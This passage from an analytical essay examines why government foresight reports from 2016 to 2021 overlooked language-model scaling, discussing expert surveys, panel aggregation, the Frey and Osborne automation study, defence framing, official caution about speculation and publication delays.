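| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | Probably agree, depending on the meaning of "understand" |

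The same people could therefore have given a ministry discouraging or encouraging advice, depending on how it put the question. Of the respondents, 57% thought that recent large models were significant steps towards AGI, and 58% thought that AGI should be an important concern for the field. About 73% also found it plausible that AI would automate enough work this century to change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. None of the statements covered how much language models would improve in five years if developers kept enlarging them, which is what a foresight body most needed to know.

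Expert advice can also mislead when advisers' preferences affect what they emphasize. The strongest correlation between answers from different parts of the survey, at 0.43, was between the views that the field focuses too much on scale and that private firms have too much influence over it. Michael and colleagues suggest that some researchers dislike corporate influence partly because companies lead the large-scale work. Yet 82% of respondents expected industry to produce the most-cited papers of the next ten years. Many of them evidently expected companies to set the field's direction and wished they would not. An adviser with these views might tell a minister a little about scaling and a lot about the neglected alternatives, believing that this restores the balance.

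If Macon-Cooney and colleagues are right, people in industry should have rated scaling higher than academics did. Michael and colleagues report the two groups separately on two other questions, but not on the scaling statements. They found that 82% of academics and 58% of people in industry thought private firms had too much influence, while 85% and 68% respectively wanted more insights from neighbouring disciplines. They also list the ten strongest correlations between a demographic group and an answer. None of these concerns scaling, and the weakest is 0.19. The 17-point gap on neighbouring disciplines produced a correlation of about 0.21, so people in industry may have been up to about 15 points more favourable to scaling, or no more favourable at all. A gap of 15 points would be a reason to include people from industry on a panel, but most of them would still have disagreed with the strongest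 claim.

The survey also casts doubt on the idea that older professors were the main obstacle. About half of the respondents said they first published in NLP in 2015 or later, after neural networks had regained popularity, so they had not built their careers on rival methods. If only the older half had rejected the strong claim about scaling, well over 17% of respondents would have accepted it. Working with neural networks every day evidently did not convince most researchers that size alone would be enough.

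These figures require some caution. The respondents were about 5% of the researchers who qualified, and 58% of them were from the United States, compared with 35% of the association's members. Twitter was the most common way they heard about the survey. The industry group was only about 70 people, most of whom described their jobs as oriented towards publication, so it may have included few of the engineers who trained the largest models. The survey also took place after the period in question, two years after GPT-3. Support for scaling could have been higher or lower in 2019, when GPT-2 was new.

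### How panels lose minority views

Even a panel with the right people on it can produce the wrong report, because the organisers have to turn many opinions into one. Suppose that a ministry had asked 20 experts in 2019 how likely it was that language models would draft usable official letters by 2025. Seventeen of them say 5%, and three who have followed the work on scaling closely say 80%. The mean is

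(17 × 5% + 3 × 80%) / 20 = 16.25%

The median, or middle answer, is 5%. An official who sees only the mean cannot tell this panel from one in which everybody said about 16%, and would probably treat the idea as unlikely but not absurd. Seeing only the median would tell the official nothing about the three dissenters, because it would still be 5% if they raised their estimate to 99% or persuaded six colleagues to join them.

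Organisers often choose the median because it protects the result from one eccentric answer. This is sensible for many questions, but it causes problems when a few people give an unusual answer because they have seen evidence that the others have not. Forecasting tournaments and surveys about AGI have the same problem.

A Delphi survey, which is common in official foresight, can increase the effect. The organisers question the same experts in several rounds and show them a summary of the answers after each one. In the example, the three dissenters learn after the first round that most of their colleagues put the chance at 5%. They may reasonably wonder whether they have overlooked something and move towards the group. If the organisers also ask for reasons and circulate them, the others may move towards the dissenters instead.

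Averaging dates also hides disagreement. The chart in *Global Trends to 2030* gives an average of 2025 for AI in white-collar jobs. That average would be the same whether nearly everyone had said 2025 or half had said 2020 and half 2030, but a government would want to prepare differently in each case.

The size of the panel matters as well. If a government had picked five people at random from those who responded to the strongest statement about scaling in 2022, the chance that none of them agreed with it would have been 0.83^5, or about 39%. With 20 people it would have been about 2%. A small committee can easily miss a minority view, and a large one will probably include it but leave it out of the summary.

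Committees that write by agreement also obscure minority views, though without any arithmetic. The AI Council's members said that the *AI Roadmap* reflected their own views and those of more than 100 other experts. Its 16 recommendations cover subjects from schools to national security. A member who thought that one kind of model would soon overshadow the rest would have had to persuade colleagues who each had a subject to protect. If someone made this argument and lost, the published text would show little sign of it.

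Publishing the whole range of answers would avoid part of the problem. Macon-Cooney and colleagues proposed a similar approach, in which the government would poll an external panel of experts on technical and social questions. They suggested modelling it on the US Economic Experts Panel at the University of Chicago's business school, which publishes its results. Readers of such a poll in 2020 could have seen that a minority of experts expected a great deal from larger language models.

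They would also have seen minorities who favoured many other approaches, including the small-data methods and neural interfaces that the AI Council preferred. No foresight body can write a scenario for every minority view. Scaling differed from the others because its supporters had published a formula and then trained a much larger model that roughly fitted it. An official who asked each minority for a prediction that had already come true would have had far fewer views to consider.

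## The view that AI was framed as job automation and autonomous weapons

Officials working on AI between 2016 and 2021 often started by asking either which workers machines would replace or what AI could do for the armed forces. On this view, neither question gave them a reason to look at a program that predicts text. Governments could have consulted well-informed experts and still missed language models if they asked only about jobs and weapons.

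### How a frame filters evidence

A frame is the question or category through which an organisation approaches a subject. It influences who gets the work, what data they collect and what they count as a finding. Suppose two government teams had read about GPT-2 in February 2019. An employment team would have asked which occupations the model could take over, and the answer was none, since by OpenAI's account it produced reasonable text only about half the time. A defence team would have asked whether it could find targets or keep aircraft flying, and it could do neither. Both teams would have been right to put the announcement aside, and neither would have had a reason to ask what a model a hundred times larger might do.

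How a team frames AI also affects whether it measures the technology's current abilities or how they change over time. A study of which jobs machines can do today measures current abilities, but scaling is a claim about change. A team could repeat such a study every few years, with accurate results each time, and still not learn what drives the improvement.

This argument leads to a different remedy from the argument about experts. Putting machine learning researchers on a panel helps little if the organisers ask them only which occupations a machine could fully take over. The most influential study of jobs and automation is a good example, because machine learning researchers took part in it.

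### How Frey and Osborne scored 702 occupations

Frey and Osborne's Oxford paper *The Future of Employment* (2013) is the source of the claim that 47% of US jobs are at high risk of automation. They started with O*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks and skills of each occupation. After merging some entries and dropping others for lack of data, they had 702 occupations, which covered about 97% of US employment.

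They then worked with a group of machine learning researchers to label 70 of these occupations by hand, choosing the ones they felt most confident about. They gave an occupation a 1 if state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. An occupation would therefore get a 0 even if a machine could do nine of its ten tasks.

To score the rest, they chose nine O*NET ratings that they thought captured the main obstacles to automation:

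- **Perception and manipulation:** finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces
- **Creative intelligence:** originality and knowledge of the fine arts
- **Social intelligence:** social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others.

A classifier learned from the 70 labelled occupations how the nine ratings relate to the labels. For each occupation it works out a number f, which it converts into a probability:

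P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f))

An f of 0 gives a probability of 50%, an f of 3 gives about 95%, and an f of −3 gives about 5%. Frey and Osborne counted probabilities above 70% as high risk and those below 30% as low risk. By these thresholds, 47% of employment was at high risk, 19% at medium risk and 33% at low risk.

They tested the classifier by training it on half of the labels and having it predict the other half, over 100 random splits. It scored 0.894 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The classifier could therefore reproduce the researchers' judgments quite well from the nine ratings, but the score doesn't show that those judgments were correct. If everyone at the workshop had shared a mistaken belief about what machines would find difficult, the classifier would have learned it and applied it to the other 632 occupations.

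None of the nine ratings measures reading or writing, so the classifier could identify work with words only indirectly, through other qualities such as the originality or persuasion it requires. The table gives some of the results.

| Occupation | Label given by hand | Probability of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 0 | 0.035 |
| Writers and authors | none | 0.038 |
| Software developers, applications | none | 0.042 |
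| Editors | none | 0.055 |
| Interpreters and translators | none | 0.38 |
| Heavy truck drivers | none | 0.79 |
| Proofreaders | none | 0.84 |
| Technical writers | 1 | 0.89 |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 1 | 0.94 |

The method put authors, editors and lawyers at low risk of automation, but paralegals and proofreaders at greater risk than truck drivers. The difference depended on whether Frey and Osborne thought the work required creativity or social skill. Much of the better-paid work met that test, and they found that the probability of automation falls as wages and education rise.

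Their reasons for the two barriers matter more than the scores. They argued that programs could already generate novelty, and that the hard part of creativity was stating human values clearly enough to encode them. On social intelligence, they pointed out that programs failed to pass for human even in typed conversation, largely because conversation relies on common sense that people find hard to articulate and would have to supply to the machine. Both arguments depend on the assumption that somebody must spell out the knowledge first. A language model avoids much of that work by learning from text in which people have already used their common sense.

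Frey and Osborne came close to this idea. They wrote that large databases of code might eventually let algorithms learn to write programs to a person's specification, and that much of a software engineer's work might soon be automatable. Yet their classifier, whose only inputs were the nine ratings, contradicted this by giving application developers a 4.2% probability of automation.

Frey and Osborne said that the 47% of US jobs they classed as high risk could potentially be automated over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", but they did not try to predict how many would disappear. They did suggest reading the probabilities as a rough timeline. Jobs in transport, production and office support would be automated first. Automation would then slow down, and a second wave would depend on progress in creative and social intelligence. On this timeline, the work of lawyers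 and novelists would be among the last to be automated.

### The White House report of 2016

Three years later the study became part of official American thinking through the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, published in December 2016, at the end of the Obama administration. Staff from the president's economic, domestic policy, budget and science offices wrote it as a sequel to a general report on AI published that October.

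The White House team set Frey and Osborne's estimate of 47% beside one of 9% from a study for the OECD. In that study, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn argued that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations, and that most occupations include some tasks a machine cannot do. Despite the gap between their estimates, the two studies agreed on who was most at risk. The White House team applied Frey and Osborne's results to wages and found that 83% of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 4% of those paying more than $40. In the OECD study, 44% of American workers who had not finished high school held highly automatable jobs, compared with 1% of those with a bachelor's degree. The debate over the headline number therefore gave officials little reason to question the shared assumption that educated workers were at low risk.

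The same assumption shaped the advice about future jobs. The Executive Office of the President expected work that needs creativity, social intelligence or general knowledge to thrive, partly because of "constraints on generative intelligence and creativity of AI technologies". In a detailed case study, it estimated how many driving jobs self-driving vehicles threatened, but it made no similar estimate for people who write for a living. It estimated the share of jobs threatened in each of six groups of drivers and arrived at a total of 2.2 to 3.1 million, more than half of them held by drivers of heavy trucks.

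In a box titled "The End of Work?", the team observed that AI was becoming more capable at language processing, translation and basic writing. This observation would earn a 2 on the four-step scale. But it supports what the team called a "more radical argument" about the long run, which is separate from the main analysis, and the policy recommendations do not depend on it.

European foresight reached similar conclusions. In a 2019 report for the EU institutions, Gaub predicted which workers automation would hit hardest, and most of them are also at high risk in Frey and Osborne's ranking. She may have had other sources, since by then many people believed that repetitive work would be automated first.

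### What defence departments counted as AI

The military framing of AI extended beyond autonomous weapons, and the US Department of Defense's definition easily covered language models. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine (2019), the department released a public summary of its 2018 AI strategy on 12 February 2019. OpenAI announced GPT-2 the same month. The department defined AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising patterns, drawing conclusions and making predictions, "whether digitally or as the smart software behind autonomous physical systems".

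The department's examples are much narrower than its definition. It planned to use AI to analyse imagery, warn the operators of aircraft, ships and vehicles of hidden dangers, predict when parts will fail, and speed up repetitive office work. It named the F-16 and F-35 fighters and the Bradley armoured vehicle as candidates for predictive maintenance. None of the examples mentions language processing, although a large defence ministry produces and reads a great deal of text. Autonomous weapons come up only in the section on ethics, where the department cites its 2012 directive on human judgment over the use of force.

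On office work, the department shared the economists' assumption. It expected automating repetitive tasks to free people for "higher-level reasoning and judgment", where it thought the human role remained critical.

Weapons were more prominent in the press. Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019) described the strategy as casting Chinese development of intelligent weapons as an existential threat to the international order. The department's summary is milder, saying that Chinese and Russian investment in military AI could erode American advantages and destabilise that order. Journalists may therefore have supplied some of the weapons framing. The best-known dispute about military AI at the time also concerned images. Thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, which aimed to speed up the analysis of drone video, and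 Google agreed to withdraw, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Pentagon spells out its rationale for embracing artificial intelligence*.

The Pentagon's division of labour may have mattered as much as its list of uses for AI. Its new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was to focus on near-term execution and adoption, while the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and other bodies handled long-term research. The centre had no use for GPT-2, which was too unreliable to adopt in 2019. DARPA funded its own projects, so another organisation's research model was not an obvious concern for it.

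The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018), a briefing for Congress, put intelligence collection and analysis first among the military fields of AI research, ahead of logistics, cyberspace operations, command and control, and autonomous vehicles. This category could have included language models, since intelligence analysts spend much of their time reading and writing. But the example it gave, from Iraq and Syria, was of algorithms that speed up the identification of targets.

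The public summary is limited evidence because the full strategy is classified and may say more about language. It is also a plan for using AI, and such plans naturally focus on tools that already work.

### The reversal in views of exposed work

The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, contributed to the 2016 report and later wrote its own two chapters on AI. The first, in its annual report for 2019, still used self-driving vehicles as its case study of how AI affects different industries and skills (Council of Economic Advisers, 2019). The second, *An Economic Framework for Understanding Artificial Intelligence* (2024), opened with examples of AI that included driving cars and "writing essays". It explained how a large language model builds an answer from many predictions about individual words, and noted that the same kind of model might also issue a refund when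 used in customer service.

The council also changed how it analysed jobs. It still measured each occupation's exposure to AI, but now also considered the complexity of each task. This approach is closer to the OECD study than to Frey and Osborne's all-or-nothing label, and can capture cases where a machine does part of a professional's work.

*Are Robots the New Chatbots*, a memo from the American think tank Third Way, describes the reversal more strongly. It says that people have historically associated automation with physical labour, but that AI since ChatGPT has transformed intellectual labour most, and that robots have developed more slowly than chatbots. This is commentary unsupported by measurements, but it shows how far the common view had moved from the one in the White House report.

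Frey and Osborne's scores may still be right. A probability of 3.8% for authors means that a machine is unlikely to take over every part of the job, which could be true even if a program can write essays. Their explanation has held up less well, because programs can now converse in text and write creatively without anyone encoding common sense or taste by hand. Foresight bodies needed the explanation more than the scores, because they could use it to decide which advances to watch for.

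### Cause or symptom

Critics of the framing argument reply that officials described AI as it was at the time. The White House team introduced recent progress with an image recognition contest, in which the best system's error rate had fallen from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015. With image recognition improving that quickly, it was reasonable to think first about driving and drone video. On this account, the framing followed from the technology and would have changed once language models improved.

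The British report of 2016 supports this reply. The Government Office for Science devoted much of it to productivity and labour markets, but evidently still noticed machines that write. The focus on jobs might even have helped, since few technologies have more obvious consequences for office work.

A third frame, disinformation, suited language models much better. OpenAI had raised the risk of misuse when it announced GPT-2. A program that writes plausible text only half the time is of little use to an employer who needs every letter to be right, but a propagandist can discard the failures. By 2021 researchers had tested GPT-3's ability to write disinformation. Still, concern about disinformation did not guarantee attention to language models. The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* warned about synthetic media but did not mention language models, and the Department of Defense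 treated elections as infrastructure that AI could help protect from attack.

Timing can help show whether the framing was a cause or a symptom. If frames merely follow the technology, official documents should have changed soon after the GPT-3 paper of May 2020, but the passages on AI in *Global Trends 2040* still ranged from labour to warfare. The council's chapters are weaker evidence because ChatGPT appeared between the 2019 and 2024 editions and could explain the change by itself. A chapter from 2021 or early 2022 would be a better test.

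Comparing teams within one government would be more convincing. Around the middle of 2020, officials working on employment, defence and disinformation could all read the same paper about GPT-3. If the teams had equal technical knowledge but only the disinformation team followed up on the paper, the framing probably made the difference. If none of them followed up, something else must explain why.

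If Frey and Osborne had repeated their exercise in late 2020, after GPT-3's release, their nine ratings would not have changed, because the ratings describe what a job demands of a person. Lawyers would have kept their label of 0, since GPT-3 could not do everything a lawyer does, and technical writers already had a 1. The new ranking would have looked much like the old one, despite the largest advance in machine writing up to that time. A government that relied on this method would have missed the change even if its staff had read every paper on scaling, so the job-automation frame had an effect independent of what officials knew about the research.

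In its 2024 chapter, the Council of Economic Advisers cited both Hestness and colleagues and Kaplan and colleagues as evidence that AI models show diminishing returns, much as each extra worker in a factory adds less than the one before. This reading is correct, since the loss falls slowly as compute grows. The council also acknowledged that adding more of every input can still produce substantial gains, but it expected further progress to depend heavily on innovations rather than simply on "ever-increasing computational or data resources". OpenAI had looked at the same kind of curve in 2020 and decided to build a model a hundred times larger.

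## The view that officials avoid speculative claims

Officials who had seen and understood OpenAI's curve might still have left it out of a published report. Any claim about what a larger model could do was a guess, and on this view government offices have strong reasons not to publish guesses. If so, better experts or a wider framing would have helped little, because officials would still have left scaling out.

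### Why leaving a claim out is safer

Suppose that in 2020 an official drafts a paragraph predicting that language models will write usable letters to citizens within five years. If the models stall, colleagues can look up who wrote it. Deleting the paragraph is safer, because even if the models improve, no text can be held against anyone and most other departments will have made the same omission.

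A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Let p be the official's probability that the prediction will come true, F the personal cost of a false alarm and M the personal cost of an omission. Publishing is the safer choice only if

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm harms the official ten times as much as an omission, the official will include a prediction only if its probability, p, exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. The reverse may be true for the public, because a mistaken paragraph does little harm and a missed change can do a lot. The public's threshold is then 1/11, or about 9%. The official would hold back every prediction with a probability between 9% and 91%, although the public would be better off reading them. The factor of ten is only an illustration, but an honest, well-informed official can believe a prediction and still delete it.

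When other departments clear a draft, they can remove more of its speculative claims. Twenty federal departments and agencies and seven White House offices sat on the subcommittee that wrote the US government's main AI report of 2016. If each of the 27 independently had a 5% chance of objecting to a sentence, and any objection removed it, the sentence would have about a 25% chance of surviving (0.95^27). In practice, departments do not object independently, and drafters can overrule some objections. Still, a bold sentence probably attracts more objections than a bland one, whether or not it is true.

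Readers may also mistake a published forecast for a policy. If a ministry predicts that software will soon draft its letters, a trade union will ask about clerical jobs and a member of parliament will ask what the minister plans to do. Officials don't face these questions when they write a private memo, so they may have told ministers more than they published.

### What studies of warning failure add

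Scholars of intelligence have studied similar problems in governments' failures to expect attacks. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), Betts drew on studies of surprise attacks from Pearl Harbor (the subject of Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book) to the Yom Kippur War of 1973. He repeated a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Each year worried colleagues predicted war and he denied it, and he "was only wrong twice". At one forecast a year he was right about 96% of the time, so he would have looked excellent to anyone who counted his errors, even though he missed both world wars.

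Betts also described how a false alarm can make later warnings less credible. The Israeli command put the probability of attack higher in May 1973 than in October, when the war came. After the May warning proved wrong, David Elazar, the chief of staff, lost credibility in arguments with intelligence officers and could not persuade his colleagues when he was right. Preserving credibility for later warnings is a more respectable reason for officials to be cautious than fear for their careers. A foresight body that had warned in 2018 of a revolution in machine writing might have found it harder to be taken seriously in 2020.

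Betts put most of the blame on leaders, who often dismissed correct estimates, and less on analysts who failed to detect the relevant data. If the same is true of technology, a paragraph on GPT-3 in a foresight report might have changed very little. Betts also doubted the usual remedies, such as worst-case analysis and appointing a devil's advocate, because they take time that leaders do not have or create new problems.

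*Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) addresses foresight more directly. Grabo, who had worked on warning for the US government for three decades, listed poor perception of threats "of low probability but potential great danger" among the errors that had outlasted the Cold War. In the foreword, James Williams, a former director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, wrote that accurate and timely warning has most often come from a minority rather than a majority consensus. Clearance by many departments tends to produce such a consensus.

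The comparison with military warning is limited because the developers of language models published their plans, whereas hostile states hide theirs. The scaling law had also held for GPT-3 by mid-2020, so an official who grouped further improvement in language models with remote catastrophes would have underestimated its probability.

### What the White House and the Lords wrote

The best-known official statement of doubt about AI's long-term future is in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2016). *Preparing for the Future* reported a consensus among private-sector experts that general AI, its term for AGI, "will not be achieved for at least decades", and said the council's technology committee agreed. The covering letter called such a system "very unlikely" in the next 20 years. The committee concluded that long-term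 concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", partly because it thought the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not those concerns were justified.

The evidence in the report is less settled than this wording suggests. A footnote gives a range of expert opinion from 2030 to centuries from now. In a survey the report cites, half of the AI researchers who responded thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. Those researchers would probably not have called it very unlikely by 2036.

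The drafters had reason to be cautious. They cited a review of 95 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put general AI within 20 years, and a study in which technology forecasts for more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. AI had also already disappointed people in language, where, as the drafters noted, early predictions about automated translation had proved "wildly optimistic".

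Still, the report does not plainly dismiss longer-term capabilities, since it recommends investing in research on them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, might have been expected to object, but its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) welcomed that recommendation and called the report "very promising".

The National Science and Technology Council also asked researchers which milestones would show that general AI might be approaching. Some suggested a single system that handles a wider range of loosely defined tasks, and others a single method that replaces several. The most commonly cited technical challenge was transfer learning, in which a model applies what it learned on one task to others. The report's example was a model trained to translate English into Spanish that could then learn much more quickly to translate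 Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. Three and a half years later, GPT-3 was a reasonable candidate for all of these milestones. The report recommended that the subcommittee monitor such milestones and regularly brief senior officials on them, but the administration that had asked for the monitoring left office three months later. Anyone who still followed the advice in 2020 had an official reason to write about language models.

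The House of Lords AI committee's *AI in the UK* (2018) has no comparable forecast in its opening discussion of general AI. Members instead described the past, writing that there had been "little to no progress" towards AGI. They had received 223 pieces of written evidence but cited one submission for this claim, from the academic Michael Wooldridge. They then used "artificial intelligence" to mean narrow AI unless they stated otherwise.

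In April 2018 this definition was a sensible way to keep an inquiry manageable. OpenAI did not announce GPT-2 until the following February, and it would be unfair to expect peers to have foreseen it. But the definition also left no category for a system such as GPT-3, as did the graphic in *Global Trends 2040*.

### How doubts about AGI spread to language models

An official who doubts AGI can easily end up ignoring language models. A program that can translate, summarise and answer questions looks like progress towards general intelligence. To an official who believes general intelligence is decades away, a prediction that such programs will soon be much better sounds like another premature claim about AGI. The official can then dismiss the prediction without looking at the measurements.

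The mistake is to treat two different predictions as one. The table compares them as they stood in mid-2020.

| | AGI will exist by 2040 | A model with ten times the training compute will have a loss about 11% lower |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Experts disagree about what would count | Anyone with the model and a test text can measure it |
| Evidence | Mostly opinion surveys and arguments | Measurements over eight orders of magnitude of compute, then GPT-3 |
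| Time to check it | Up to 20 years | However long it takes to train the larger model |
| Record of similar predictions | Long and poor | Short and good |

A person could think AGI impossible and still accept the prediction on the right. A government could also have prepared for better machine writing without taking a position on AGI.

Officials can reply that ministers needed to know whether the next model would be able to draft a contract or a convincing fraudulent email. Predicting such abilities from a lower loss was indeed speculative.

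Avoiding speculation is a fair reason to leave out a scenario, which is step 4 on the scale used earlier, but a much weaker reason to stay on step 1. When *Global Trends 2040* was published in March 2021, GPT-3 had existed for ten months, and mentioning it required no prediction. Neither did reporting published results that larger models had so far made fewer errors. Aversion to speculation cannot explain why the report omitted both, unless officials were so wary of AGI that they avoided anything associated with it.

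### Speculation that officials did publish

Foresight bodies clearly allowed speculation, including some about AI, and they published plenty of it in these years. *Global Trends 2040* included a runaway AI and a food catastrophe, the European Defence Agency published a story of AI as a god, and Gaub made a claim about machines that rival human intelligence.

A narrower version of the explanation fits these cases better. Officials may avoid predictions that readers can soon check, but make remote or vague ones much more freely. Nobody will know for a long time whether it was a mistake to list runaway AI as an existential risk, but a prediction about machine-written letters in 2025 could embarrass the official who made it while they were still working. If so, predictions about scaling were at a disadvantage because they were specific.

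*Global Trends 2040* doesn't fit this view well, because it gives a figure of 64 billion connected devices for 2025. But the National Intelligence Council took that figure from someone else's estimates, which offers some protection if it turns out to be wrong. The White House report similarly credited its view of general AI to private-sector experts. For language models, officials would have had to combine OpenAI's figures on compute with the scaling law and publish the result as their own.

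Speculation about AI might also have fared worse than speculation about disease or food partly because of its association with science fiction. The White House report mentioned science fiction stories when it described machines escaping human control, and the Lords committee complained in *AI in the UK* that popular culture was "light-years away" from the reality. Several witnesses told the committee that such images drew attention to remote threats like superintelligence and away from immediate problems. Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* said that putting robots or AI in a headline guaranteed twice as many clicks.

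Members of the committee then had this experience themselves. Holmes, who worked on the 2018 inquiry, recalled in a later Lords debate, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report*, that of all the lines the committee offered the media, the one the press wanted was something like "Killer robots will destroy humanity, says Lords committee". After coverage like that, a cautious press office would probably ask for fewer remarks about the distant future. But the ridicule was about robots and superintelligence, and a passage about software that drafts letters would hardly have produced such a headline. The association with science fiction could therefore have discouraged officials from making claims about language models only if they already thought of those models as part of the AGI debate.

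Earlier disappointments are a better reason for doubt because they were real, and some had cost governments money. The Lords committee recalled that the Lighthill report of 1973 had criticised much of British AI research, and that the Alvey Programme, a £350 million computing initiative, had failed in the 1980s to make British IT businesses more competitive. DARPA cut its AI funding by a third between 1987 and 1989. The committee expected interest to last longer this time because companies were already selling products that used AI, but it thought the excitement was unlikely to last indefinitely and that "a note of caution" would be wise.

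Avoiding speculative claims was reasonable in 2018, when officials had little to go on except the history of the field. It was less reasonable after the GPT-3 paper, because the case for scaling now rested on a tested formula, which earlier enthusiasts had usually lacked. Officials who still relied on the history in 2021 gave a general pattern more weight than the specific evidence.

AI may also have lacked a department with a reason to press for its inclusion in foresight reports. Health ministries want these reports to cover pandemics, and agriculture ministries want them to cover food. Many departments had an interest in particular uses of AI in 2016, but it is hard to name one whose responsibilities depended on how well machines would write in ten years. Without such a sponsor, nobody would defend a sentence on language models when another department objected. This argument is plausible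 but rests mostly on inference. Runaway AI had no obvious sponsor either, yet the National Intelligence Council listed it, though without giving it a scenario.

### What changed after ChatGPT

By 2023 British officials were publishing much bolder material. In October of that year the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published *Future risks of frontier AI*. It defines "frontier AI" as general-purpose models at least as capable as the best of the day, most of which were then LLMs or closely related systems. GO-Science did not find enough evidence to rule out that a future system could pose an existential threat, but noted that many experts thought this highly unlikely.

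The paper also separates language models from AGI. The experts GO-Science consulted gave dates for AGI from 2025 to 2070, and some said never, so they agreed no more than the experts in the 2016 White House footnote. This time officials did not wait for agreement. They argued that a model's risks come from what it can do and how people use it, and that a focus on AGI "may not be productive". They cited scaling laws as some basis for prediction and thought it almost certain that models would become more capable over the next few years, provided developers still had the data, compute, money and skills. They also listed possible obstacles, such as a shortage of good training data or a plateau in the scaling laws.

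The follow-up, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), describes five futures and scores the capability of AI in each from 1 to 5.

| Scenario | Capability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | Capable open-source models cause serious harm through misuse and accidents |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | Narrow systems owned by technology companies displace workers, and the public reacts angrily |
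| AI "Wild West" | 3 | Many groups run moderately capable systems, some built for malicious use |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | People come to depend on a system that may be too general to evaluate fully |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | Progress is slower than many expected, and investors lose interest |

This clearly reaches step 4. Including a scenario in which progress disappoints also partly solved the problem of false alarms, because if progress had stopped in 2024, nobody could have said that GO-Science had ignored the possibility.

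The April 2025 version of the October paper is headed "Not a statement of government policy". GO-Science also wrote the scenarios "policy off", leaving out any new measures the British government might take, so that departments could test their own ideas against them. Readers therefore cannot mistake a scenario for a plan. Both choices suggest that officials did worry about readers taking foresight for policy, and that they could publish drastic possibilities once they had dealt with that worry.

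This does not show that the worry had kept language models out of earlier reports, because disclaimers were already common. The Joint Military Intelligence College, which published Grabo's book, stated in 2002 that its views did not necessarily reflect official policy. *Global Trends 2040* also has a disclaimer in its foreword, which offered much the same protection as GO-Science had, but the report does not mention GPT-3.

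Other changes between 2021 and 2023 are more likely causes. ChatGPT had made the abilities of language models obvious to ministers and voters, so silence was now the riskier choice for an official. GO-Science said it had developed the scenarios quickly to inform the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, so the work also had a deadline and government backing. Leaving the subject out had become much riskier, and officials responded in the way the earlier calculation predicts.

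Officials remained cautious about remote risks, but this caution no longer kept language models out of the discussion. A later Lords committee compared the likely effect of LLMs on society with that of the internet. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, said the government should not miss opportunities out of caution over "far-off and improbable risks", according to the technology news site DIGIT. Other public bodies now discuss those risks in their own names. Westminster Brief reports that a peer quoted the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, on AI systems that might evade human control, and quoted a similar warning from the government's AI Security Institute.

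## The view that foresight relied on literature that came too late

On this view, foresight bodies overlooked scaling because the literature they relied on did not yet cover it. A cautious official can avoid the charge of speculation by citing only peer-reviewed research. This keeps much of the hype out of government reports, but peer-reviewed research takes time to appear.

A delay of a year or two does little harm in many fields, but OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest AI training runs was growing about tenfold a year. If that continued, a report based on two-year-old papers would describe systems trained with about a hundredth of the compute then in use.

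### Three delays between a result and a report

Publication delay is the time between a result and its appearance in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Collection delay is the time between that publication and its inclusion in the review article, survey or database that foresight staff consult. Release delay is the time between when the authors stop gathering evidence and when their report comes out.

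Evidence can stay in use for years. Gaub's report of April 2019 used a survey from 2015, and the White House team of December 2016 relied partly on a study from 2013. Few foresight reports give enough dates to measure each delay separately, but the Joint Research Centre (JRC) does in its lists of weak signals, which it compiles from peer-reviewed papers. The table shows the progress of the scaling-law and GPT-3 papers towards the list for 2020, which Eulaerts, Joanny and colleagues (2021) published in *Weak signals in Science and Technologies*. Both papers began as preprints, which authors post online without waiting for peer review.

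| Date | Event | Consequence for the list |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Kaplan and colleagues post the scaling laws | Anyone can read the paper, but it remains a preprint and does not enter the peer-reviewed literature |
| May 2020 | Brown and colleagues post the GPT-3 paper | Anyone can read it, but it is not yet peer-reviewed |
| December 2020 | The GPT-3 paper appears at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and the JRC's data end | Publication delay of about six months |
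| January to March 2021 | The JRC runs its search | The paper counts only if the database already includes it |
| Later in 2021 | The JRC releases the list | Release delay of up to a year |

The GPT-3 paper may just have made it into the data, but one paper would not have been enough, because the JRC searches for terms that several publications share. Most follow-up work on GPT-3 could not pass peer review until 2021. The first list that could reasonably have included GPT-3 was therefore the next one, *Weak signals in Science and Technologies in 2021* (Eulaerts, Joanny and colleagues, 2022), published two years after the preprint. The scaling-law paper could influence a list only indirectly, through reviewed papers that used its vocabulary.

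### How the Joint Research Centre finds weak signals

The JRC began developing this method in 2018 to complement its work with expert panels. It is a useful test case because the search starts from publications rather than opinions, so a majority of experts who doubted scaling could not have excluded it at the outset.

For the 2021 list, the JRC's software, TIM Trends, built a dictionary of 7,884,935 concepts. It extracted words, phrases and acronyms from the titles, abstracts and keywords of about 11 million scientific publications from 2015 to 2021, and grouped different spellings of the same idea. For each concept, it then collected the matching publications since 1996 from Scopus, a database that covers more than 36,000 journals, most of them peer-reviewed.

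The software then ranked the concepts by an indicator that the JRC calls activeness:

activeness = publications in the most recent years / all publications since 1996

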